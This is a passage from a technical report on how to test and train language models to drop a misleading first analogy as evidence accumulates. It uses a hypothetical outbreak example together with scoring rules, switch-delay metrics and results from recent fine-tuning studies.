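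The test should include many cases in which the first analogy is right. Li, Chen and colleagues built their sequences so that the same surprising observation could come from random noise, a lasting exception, a change within the familiar kind of rule, or a new kind of rule. A negative influenza test could likewise come from a laboratory error, a peculiarity of one ward, a new influenza strain that the test misses, or a different disease. A model that drops the influenza analogy in all four cases is treating every surprise as a reason to change analogies.

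The test should also include some uninformative reports. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) includes a condition in which a source is right exactly half the time, so the model should keep its answer.

The Martingale Score also depends on how often the first analogy is right. If researchers only include outbreaks where influenza turns out to be wrong, even an ideal observer's belief in influenza will usually fall, and most where it started highest, so the observer will get a strongly negative score. To avoid this, influenza has to be right in about 70% of the cases where the initial evidence supports a 70% belief in it.

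Finally, the model needs a "none of these" option at every checkpoint, and that option must be the right answer in some cases. Otherwise, the test can't show whether the model would reject both influenza and SARS as analogies when neither fits.

### Where the first analogy comes from

The test should present each outbreak in three versions with identical reports. In the first, the prompt supplies an analogy. In the second, the model chooses its own. In the third, the prompt doesn't mention analogies and asks only for forecasts, such as how fast the illness will spread.

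The analogy supplied in the prompt should come from someone who clearly knows nothing about the patients. If it came from a local doctor who thinks the illness resembles influenza, it would be evidence, and the model should give it some weight. An ideal observer would behave the same way with or without an uninformed person's analogy, so any extra delay when it is included would be caused by the analogy.

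Comparing supplied analogies with chosen ones is harder, because a model will tend to choose analogies that it would rate as convincing. To address this, researchers can let one copy of the model choose an analogy, then supply the same analogy to another copy. If the first copy takes longer to leave it, choosing the analogy probably matters. They could also use the design that shows or hides a model's earlier answer to test whether the wording of that answer causes the delay.

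The test should also vary the order of the reports. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which people guess a category from a series of numbers. When the series is 30, 33, 24, 21, 36, 31, 39, people settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31, which doesn't fit. Order can affect language models too. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a model made different final predictions when it saw the same observations in different orders, while a standard statistical method made the same predictions each time.

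An ideal observer reaches the same final conclusion whatever the order of the reports, but the right moment to switch depends on the order. In the original port-city order, the observer switches to SARS at the second report and to "none of these" at the third. If the report of silent spread comes first and the negative tests come last, the probability of influenza rises to 0.90 after the first report and 0.93 after the second, and the observer switches from influenza to "none of these" at the third without ever favoring SARS. Researchers therefore have to recalculate the right moment for every order.

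### Asking without changing the answer

Asking a model for its belief adds text to its context, and that text can change the next answer. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context. The model's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling, even though it received no new evidence. In a test with five checkpoints, this drift could look like a response to the news.

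The wording of the request matters too. In *Ask WhAI* (2025), a model that gave a diagnosis and then had to justify it moved from caution towards belief, apparently to stay consistent with its own answer. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014) notes that people who revise an opinion step by step tend to give the latest information more weight. Frequent questions could therefore make a model seem either less or more likely to revise its analogy than it would be in ordinary use.

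Researchers can handle this by running the same outbreak in several ways:

- A fresh copy of the model reads all the reports so far and answers once, as in the triage study, with no earlier answers in view.
- The model answers after every report in one conversation and can see what it said before.
- The model reads the reports in one conversation and answers only at the end.
- The model answers repeatedly in one conversation, but no new reports arrive.

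If a model is late to drop its analogy only when its earlier answers are visible, that would suggest commitment to those answers. If the answers change just as much without new reports, the questions are probably causing the change. Researchers can also copy a conversation at any point, ask the question in the copy, and continue the original without it, which is impossible with people.

A long conversation may affect a model simply by being long. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* controls for this with a neutral history. A Qwen model changed its search strategy in 100% of trials with no history, in 87% after a neutral history, and in 23.5% after a history of fruitless searches about as long as the neutral one. So 13 points of the drop came from having any history at all, and 63.5 came from what the history contained. A test of analogies needs the same kind of neutral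 conversation for comparison.

### Switch delay and false switches

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) used a format close to the one proposed here. Eight models read evidence about a cyberattack over four to six turns and named the group responsible after each one. The models could see their earlier answers and rarely revised the first one. This does not by itself show stubbornness, because a model that named the right group at the start had no reason to change. The paper recorded the first turn at which a model was correct, which may differ from the turn at which the evidence should have convinced it.

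*Switch delay* is the number of reports from when the evidence starts to favour another comparison class to when the model adopts that class. If the evidence favours SARS from the second report and the model adopts SARS at the fifth, the delay is 3.

A *false switch* is a switch to another comparison class while the evidence so far still favours the current one. If an unusual run of results makes SARS more probable than influenza for a day, a model that switches to SARS that day hasn't made a false switch, even if the illness turns out to be influenza.

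Imagine 100 outbreaks with six or more reports each. In 50 of them, a reliable laboratory gets negative influenza tests, and the evidence favours SARS from then on. In the other 50, the negative tests come from a laboratory with a record of spoiling its samples, so influenza should stay ahead throughout. Four invented models might do as follows:

| Model | Average delay when the evidence turns | False switches in the other 50 outbreaks |
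|---|---|---|
| Drops influenza after any negative test | 0 | 50 |
| Never drops influenza | Never switches | 0 |
| Tosses a coin after each report and switches on heads | About 1 | About 49 |
| Weighs each report, with some mistakes | 1 | 4 |

The model that ignores where the tests came from scores best on delay alone, and the one that never switches scores best on false switches alone. If the coin tosser still favours influenza when the evidence turns, it switches after one extra report on average, as does the model that weighs the evidence. But the coin tosser has only a 1 in 64 chance of getting through six reports without a switch, so it makes about 49 false switches, compared with 4 for the model that weighs the evidence.

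Researchers also need to report how often a model never switches. If they left those cases out, a model that switches at once in 10 outbreaks and never in the other 40 would have an average delay of zero. Fifty outbreaks are also too few to compare two good models, which would take several hundred. With 4 false switches in 50 outbreaks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%.

It isn't always clear when a model should leave an analogy. In the port city example, whether "none of these" leads after the third report depends on its small initial probability, and a model shouldn't be penalized for choosing a different one. A test should count delay only where the ideal observer would switch under any reasonable prior. In other cases, comparing the model's probabilities with the range those priors allow is more informative.

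The analogy a model names and the forecasts it makes may also change at different times. In one experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues, language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters could pay to bring in a richer set of rules. At the points where an ideal decision maker would have paid, the models' predictions had already shifted towards the richer rules 53% to 65% of the time, yet ten of the thirteen models never chose to pay. A test that recorded only their choices would have missed this shift.

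Even the ideal decision maker usually waited until well after the richer rule had become more probable, because adopting it had a drawback. Similarly, a chatbot could be right to rate SARS as more likely and still advise leaving expensive isolation rules unchanged for another day. Testers should therefore ask the model separately for its comparison class, forecasts that depend on that class, and advice.

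### Has the model just recognised the event?

A model that has read about an outbreak in training may switch analogies at the right moment because it remembers what happened. He and colleagues tried to rule this out by using questions whose answers became known only after the models' training data ended. Akke and colleagues ran each task with its real names, with generic labels such as "ligand 1", and with unrelated words such as types of car or tree. They dropped one set of materials from the main results because the models showed strong signs of having memorised it.

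Even with the names changed, a model could recognise a famous outbreak, such as the early weeks of Covid-19, from the symptoms and the order of events. One check is to show a separate copy of the model only the first report and ask it to predict the later ones. If it predicts them much better than the first report allows, it has probably recognised the event.

Researchers could also keep the real opening and replace the later reports with invented ones that point to a different disease. A model that still gives the historical answer is relying on memory. A model that follows the new reports may also have recognised the opening, but it isn't repeating the real outcome from memory.

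Researchers need to repeat these checks for every new model, since an event missing from one model's training data may be in the next model's. Invented outbreaks may also end up in a later model's training data once they are published, so researchers should keep some cases private.

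## How training could reward leaving an analogy in time

The easiest way to get a model to reconsider an analogy is to ask it to. A prompt can tell the model to consider several comparison classes, or to start from a prior and update it. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such instructions improve forecasts. The researchers added 37 instructions, one at a time, to a plain request for a probability, and used each version to ask four models from 2024 the same 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024. The table shows how some of the instructions changed the Brier score, which averaged a little over 0.2. Negative changes are improvements.

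| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 |
| Consider several comparison classes | −0.004 |
| Reason by analogy | −0.002 |
| Avoid anchoring | +0.001 |
| Start with a prior and update it | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and pick one | +0.033 |

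Only the last two changes had a reliable effect in the main analysis, and both made forecasts worse. Asking for several comparison classes made almost no difference. The first two instructions passed a simpler statistical test, so thinking about past cases may help a little. With the Bayesian instruction, forecasts were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models copied the form of Bayesian updating without being able to do it. Longer prompts that combined several instructions didn't reliably help either, even with OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

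The models answered each question once and received no news, so the results don't show whether the same instructions would help a model give up an earlier view on day nine of an outbreak.

Gao and colleagues tested instructions on the number series in which Qwen3-32B overreacted to the latest value, a task where evidence keeps arriving. On series with no persistence, telling the model to act as a sophisticated rational investor barely changed its overshoot, from 46% to 47%, and warning it about this bias lowered the overshoot only to 44%. The warning worked better on the most persistent series, where the overshoot fell from 26% to 15%.

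### Three kinds of training

Training changes a model's weights, so its effects don't depend on anyone remembering to add an instruction. In the port city, a developer could train a model in three ways.

The first method is imitation, in which the developer writes many outbreak scenarios with known likelihoods, calculates what an ideal observer would believe after each report, and fine-tunes the model to give the same probabilities. After the negative influenza tests, the model would learn to answer 0.06 for influenza, 0.81 for SARS and 0.12 for "none of these".

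The second way is to reward the model's probabilities at every checkpoint. After each report, the model gives its own probabilities, and a program scores them against either the ideal observer's belief or the illness's true identity. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model answers the same prompt several times, and training favours the answers that scored above their average.

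The third method is to reward only the final outcome, such as whether the model named the right illness by the end. This is the easiest method to apply to real events, because nobody has to work out what answer the evidence supported on day two. But a model that stuck with influenza until the last report and then switched would get the same reward as one that switched on time.

### Imitating educated guesses

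Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) tested imitation on a flight-booking task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, a simulated customer considers three flights that differ in departure time, length, number of stops and price. The model recommends one, then learns which the customer preferred. It has to infer the customer's tastes from these choices.

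Qiu and colleagues could calculate an ideal observer's beliefs exactly because there were only 624 possible customers. This observer, the "Bayesian Assistant", began by treating all customers as equally likely, updated its beliefs after each choice and recommended the flight that then looked best. They fine-tuned some copies of each model on the assistant's recommendations and other copies on the flights the customers actually preferred. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations after the first and fifth rounds. Guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

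| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 → 37 | 50 → 61 | 57 → 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 → 38 | 48 → 62 | 57 → 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 → 37 | 43 → 53 | 55 → 68 |

The Bayesian Assistant improved from 58% to 81%, and people who tried the task improved from 39% to 47%. The untrained models hardly improved after the first round. Models trained on either the assistant's guesses or the correct answers did keep improving, but training on the guesses worked better, even though many of them were wrong.

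In theory, training on correct answers should also work. *Everything Is Prediction* points out that the usual way of training a model to predict text already amounts to a proper scoring rule, under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. With unlimited examples, a model trained on correct answers should therefore learn to predict customers' choices as well as the evidence allows. With limited examples, chance probably makes this harder to learn, because nobody can know after one round which flight a customer will prefer next. The correct answer depends partly on chance, while the assistant's guess contains only what the evidence supports.

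The same would apply to outbreaks. If a developer labelled every report about Covid-19 "new illness", starting with the report of the first patient's fever, the model would learn from early labels that nobody could have worked out at the time.

The training carried over to other tasks. Gemma's final accuracy on hotel recommendations was 37% untrained, 53% after training on correct flights and 66% after training on Bayesian guesses. On a shopping task with real products, the figures were 54%, 61% and 73%. Qiu and colleagues also tested the models with 500 people in place of the simulated customers. The untrained models did well from the first round, because most people want similar things, but they didn't improve in later rounds, while the fine-tuned models did. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes this kind of default as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest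 option. The default resembles a first comparison class because it is right for most customers, but a model has to leave it for the few who would pay more for a direct flight.

All of these tasks involve working out someone's tastes from their choices, so they resemble one another more than they resemble an outbreak. The fine-tuned models were also small and didn't reason before answering.

### Does the training change beliefs or only answers?

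A model could learn to imitate good recommendations without forming good beliefs about the customer. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (October 2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined the internals of the Gemma models from the flight study. The model trained on Bayesian guesses chose the same flight as the ideal observer 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on correct answers.

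The researchers used probes to read each model's beliefs about the customer from its internal states, then calculated exactly which flight to recommend given those beliefs. For the model trained on Bayesian guesses, this raised agreement with the ideal observer only from 84% to 86%. That model was already using its beliefs about as well as it could, so most of its remaining errors came from inaccurate beliefs. For the model trained on correct answers, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, which suggests that its internal states contained useful information about the customer that its recommendations didn't reflect.

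The researchers also altered the models' internal states to represent a different belief, such as a strong preference for low prices, and checked whether each model changed its recommendation when it should and kept it otherwise. The model trained on Bayesian guesses scored 77%, and the other scored 52%, close to chance. This is good evidence that the first model's beliefs affect what it recommends. But the researchers had to alter many layers and words at once to get any effect, so the belief isn't stored in one place that someone could easily check.

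If this holds for analogies, which nobody has tested, a model trained only on correct final diagnoses might form a reasonable belief that an illness resembles SARS and still give advice that doesn't follow from that belief.

### Training on whole distributions

Qiu and colleagues trained models on a single recommendation per round. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on full probability distributions. They had a language model invent nearly 15,000 scenarios, such as a few results from a made-up sports contest, and write a program for each one modeling how hidden facts, like each player's strength, lead to the results. Running the program backwards from the results gives a probability for every possible strength from 0 to 100. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on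 these distributions and, for comparison, other copies on the averages alone.

Distributions worked better than averages on nearly every measure. On a separate test of estimating real-world quantities, Llama 3 8B's average error fell from 29.0 to 23.3. On general knowledge questions, the typical gap between its confidence and accuracy fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

The flight task results are less encouraging. Llama's accuracy rose only from 37.8% to 39.3%. Its log loss, which measures how little probability a model gives to the right answer, fell from 2.91 to 1.25, still worse than the 1.10 a model would get by always giving each flight a probability of one third. Llama had become much less overconfident without learning much from the customers' choices. In an outbreak, training like this might turn a chatbot that is wrongly sure of influenza into one that is unsure about everything, which would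 be an improvement but not a revision of its first analogy.

Gao and colleagues had more success with training than with warnings. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 30,000 examples in which the target was the best possible forecast given the series so far. On new data of the same kind, its overshoot on series with no persistence fell from 46% to 7%, no longer distinguishable from zero.

A second experiment used the return that actually followed, because nobody knows the best possible forecast for a real stock. The untrained model forecast that recent gains would continue, raising its forecast by 0.39 points for every point of the latest month's return. After training on returns from 2001 to 2011, it lowered its forecast by 0.12 points for every point when tested on returns from 2016 to 2024. This shows that noisy outcomes can change how a model responds to news if there are enough of them.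 But the experiment had new outcomes every month from hundreds of companies, and outbreaks are much rarer.

### Scoring the port city

To reward a model for its probabilities, a developer needs a way to score them. Under the logarithmic rule, an answer's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever turned out to be true. If the true probabilities are $p_i$ and the model answers $q_i$, its expected score is

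$$\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$$

The expected score is highest when the model answers with the true probabilities $p_i$, so the rule is proper. Any other answer $q_i$ lowers the expected score by $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$.

After the first port-city report, in which most patients were over 60, the ideal observer's probabilities were 0.75 for influenza, 0.22 for SARS and 0.03 for "none of these". The table compares this answer with a hasty one, which already favors an unknown illness, and a stubborn one, which puts almost all the probability on influenza. The first row uses unrounded probabilities.

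| Answer after the first report | Score if influenza-like (75%) | Score if like SARS (22%) | Score if none of these (3%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian: 0.75 / 0.22 / 0.03 | −0.28 | −1.54 | −3.43 | −0.66 |
| Hasty: 0.30 / 0.10 / 0.60 | −1.20 | −2.30 | −0.51 | −1.42 |
| Stubborn: 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.01 | −0.02 | −4.61 | −4.61 | −1.15 |

The Bayesian answer has the best expected score, but it doesn't score best every time. If the illness proves to be of no known kind, the hasty answer scores −0.51 and the Bayesian answer −3.43, so a model trained on that event alone would learn to be hasty. A model trained only on an outbreak that proves to be influenza, which happens three times in four, would learn to be stubborn, because the stubborn answer scores best there. Training rewards the Bayesian answer only if it averages scores over many outbreaks.

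Those outbreaks have to include ones where the first analogy was right. A developer who wants a model to abandon wrong analogies might collect only well-known outbreaks in which everyone expected influenza and the cause was something else. In that collection, the best answer after the first report would assign probabilities of 0 to influenza, 0.87 to SARS and 0.13 to "none of these". The model would learn to reject influenza after a report that most of the patients were old, even though that report slightly favours influenza.

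### Why not pay the model to switch?

Suppose the developer adds a bonus each time the model changes its leading comparison class. After the first report, the model could answer 0.48 for influenza, 0.49 for SARS and 0.03 for "none of these". This puts SARS narrowly in front and lowers the expected score by only about 0.16, so any larger bonus would reward the switch. Giving the bonus only when the new class is right would help somewhat, but a bonus above about 0.75 would still have the same effect. In both cases, the model would learn to switch whenever the expected bonus exceeds the expected loss in score. A penalty for switching could instead teach the model to keep its leading class even when the evidence favors another.

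A bonus isn't needed anyway, because a proper score already penalises delay. If the model kept its earlier answer of 0.75, 0.22 and 0.03 after the negative influenza tests, its expected score would be −1.69, compared with −0.60 for the updated answer. If every checkpoint is scored, a late model can expect to lose points at each one until it switches. The forecasting tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied penalised delay in the same way.

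The choice of scoring rule also affects whether the model keeps some probability on "none of these". Under the logarithmic rule, a model that gives this option a probability of zero scores minus infinity if the illness is new. Under the quadratic rule behind the Brier score, cutting the probability from 0.03 to zero after the first report raises the expected penalty by only about 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 2. The quadratic rule avoids infinite penalties, which would disrupt training, but it gives the model almost no incentive to keep a small probability that it may need two reports later. One compromise would be to use the logarithmic rule and require the model to give every option a probability of at least, say, 0.01.

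### Rewards at every checkpoint

The closest test of checkpoint rewards is in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a benchmark called BeliefTrack. In one of its two tasks, the model sees groups of three numbers, is told whether each group follows a hidden rule, and lists the rules that are still possible. In the other, it reads measurements from an electrical circuit and lists the faults that could explain them. A program works out the correct list after every turn.

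Xu and colleagues used a reward that gives partial credit. If $\hat{B}$ is the model's list and $B$ is the correct one, the reward is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either:

$$r = \frac{|\hat{B} \cap B|}{|\hat{B} \cup B|}$$

If two faults are still possible and the model lists those two plus one more, it gets 2/3.

The training used two kinds of turn. In one, new evidence only repeated what the model already knew, so its list should have stayed the same. In the other, a message corrected an earlier piece of evidence, so the list should have changed. The researchers also tested a third kind, not used in training, in which someone added irrelevant text, such as an appeal to authority. The table shows failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B, in percent. The rates look high because a case counted as a failure if the model got it wrong in any of several attempts.

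| Task and failure | Untrained | Given instructions | Trained on rules | Trained on circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: didn't keep the right list | 47.0 | 49.0 | 6.0 | 31.0 |
| Rules: didn't update after a correction | 60.0 | 69.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| Rules: swayed by irrelevant text | 83.7 | 81.4 | 18.6 | 41.9 |
| Circuits: didn't keep the right list | 43.2 | 47.4 | 20.0 | 12.1 |
| Circuits: didn't update after a correction | 62.7 | 63.5 | 21.4 | 15.9 |
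| Circuits: swayed by irrelevant text | 95.4 | 81.4 | 34.9 | 16.3 |

After training, failures fell by an average of 70.9% across both tasks and both models. Detailed instructions on how to track the evidence did little to help this model and sometimes made it perform worse. Training on one task also helped with the other, though less.

BeliefTrack's most useful result for analogies is that training reduced both missed revisions and unnecessary ones. In Belief-R, models that revised well often did worse when no revision was needed, which suggested that training might only replace one error with the other. BeliefTrack shows that training can avoid this trade-off, at least when the reward depends on being right instead of on revising.

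Training also helped when corrections came late. Untrained models failed more often when a correction came many turns after the faulty evidence, as it might in a week of outbreak reports, while models trained on the same task failed at a fairly steady rate as the delay grew.

However, BeliefTrack is much tidier than an outbreak. Each piece of evidence either rules a hypothesis out or doesn't, so the model never has to weigh a weak report against a strong one. Corrections are labelled, and the right answer is always among the options. Xu and colleagues also warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant text could become less responsive to legitimate feedback. For example, it might treat a frightened nurse's message that healthy visitors are falling ill as irrelevant because of its emotional tone.

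### What the final outcome leaves out

Rewarding only the final outcome gives a model little guidance about what to believe along the way. In *ABBEL*, Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) studied models that keep a written summary of the information so far and act on it instead of rereading everything. The summaries often left out information or contained mistakes, which the models then carried forward. On a shared coding task, models rewarded only for success at the end performed 21% worse than models that could see the full history. Grading each summary by how well the earlier information could be reconstructed from it cut the gap to 8%.

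A grade like this would discourage a chatbot from reducing a week of reports to "probably influenza-like", because nobody could recover the test results from that note. But it only checks whether the chatbot kept the information, so a summary could record every negative test accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, directly compared rewards for beliefs with rewards for decisions. They trained Qwen3-8B on made-up data, hailstorm forecasts and clinical notes, using tasks where they knew the true probability $p^*$. If the model answered $\hat{p}$, its belief reward was

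$$r = 1 - (\hat{p} - p^*)^2$$

When the model had to make a decision, the prompt specified how bad each kind of mistake would be, and the reward depended on how close the model's choice came to the best one.

Each reward mostly improved what it measured. Training on beliefs made the model's probabilities more accurate but improved its decisions much less when it made them in a separate conversation. Training on decisions improved the decisions but barely changed the probabilities, and much of the gain disappeared when the model had to state a probability first. Sun and colleagues suggest that the decision-trained model had learned a shortcut from the evidence to the action.

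Rewarding a model only for its decisions does little to train its beliefs. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for recommending unnecessary isolation and 9 points for failing to recommend isolation when it was needed. Isolation is then the better choice whenever the chance that people without symptoms spread the illness is above 10%. A model that estimates this chance at 15% and one that estimates it at 95% both recommend isolation and get the same reward, despite their very different views of the illness.

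Using half the training examples for beliefs and half for decisions was the most dependable approach. It improved both, whether or not the model could see its stated probability when it decided. Rewarding the model for acting on its stated probability worked very well when the model could see that probability, but less well when it couldn't. A chatbot trained with that reward might give sensible isolation advice right after naming a comparison class, but worse advice to someone who simply asks whether to stay at home. Geng and colleagues measured beliefs both by what models said and by which actions they took, and a reward for revising analogies should also depend on both.

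### Moving to real events

None of these studies trained a model to leave an analogy, so this is a proposal. A developer could first train the model to imitate an ideal observer on invented outbreaks. The next stage would reward the model for accurate probabilities after every report and, in some examples, for good forecasts and advice too. The Martingale Score from He and colleagues could be part of the reward, but not all of it, because a model that never changed its beliefs would also score well.

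Real outbreaks could come last in training, and their main problem is that there are so few. In the scored example, the Bayesian answer beats the one that sticks with the first analogy by 0.50 on average, but the difference varies so much between outbreaks that detecting it reliably would take about 30 similar ones. Scoring the model ten times during one outbreak doesn't solve this, because all ten scores depend on the same final diagnosis.

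Scoring the model on how well it predicts the next report might help. After the first port-city report, the ideal observer gives negative influenza tests a probability of 24%, while someone certain of influenza gives them 2%. When the tests come back negative, their scores are −1.44 and −3.91, which can be calculated before there is a final diagnosis. Scoring predictions this way would also provide outcomes on many more subjects, because bank runs and coups produce daily reports too. But a model could learn to predict tomorrow's reports from today's without forming a view about what kind of event it is dealing with.

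Developers could instead train a model to match human forecasters, whose probabilities are available immediately, but the model would also copy the forecasters' mistakes. A model trained on the expectations of British pandemic planners before 2020 would have learned to expect influenza. Gao and colleagues suspect that something similar has already happened with stock forecasts, because models learn from text in which many people expect recent trends to continue, and the people who rate models' answers may expect the same. Human forecasts may still be useful for events where nothing better exists, particularly if the eventual outcome also counts towards the reward.

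Invented outbreaks avoid both problems, but whoever invents them decides which kinds of illness are possible and how common each one is. The model will learn to predict new illnesses far too often if a third of the training outbreaks involve one. With no such outbreaks in training, it may be slow to detect a new illness when one appears, like the small networks that Li, Chen and colleagues trained on sequences without the richer rules. Developers have to choose a proportion even though nobody knows the right one for real events.
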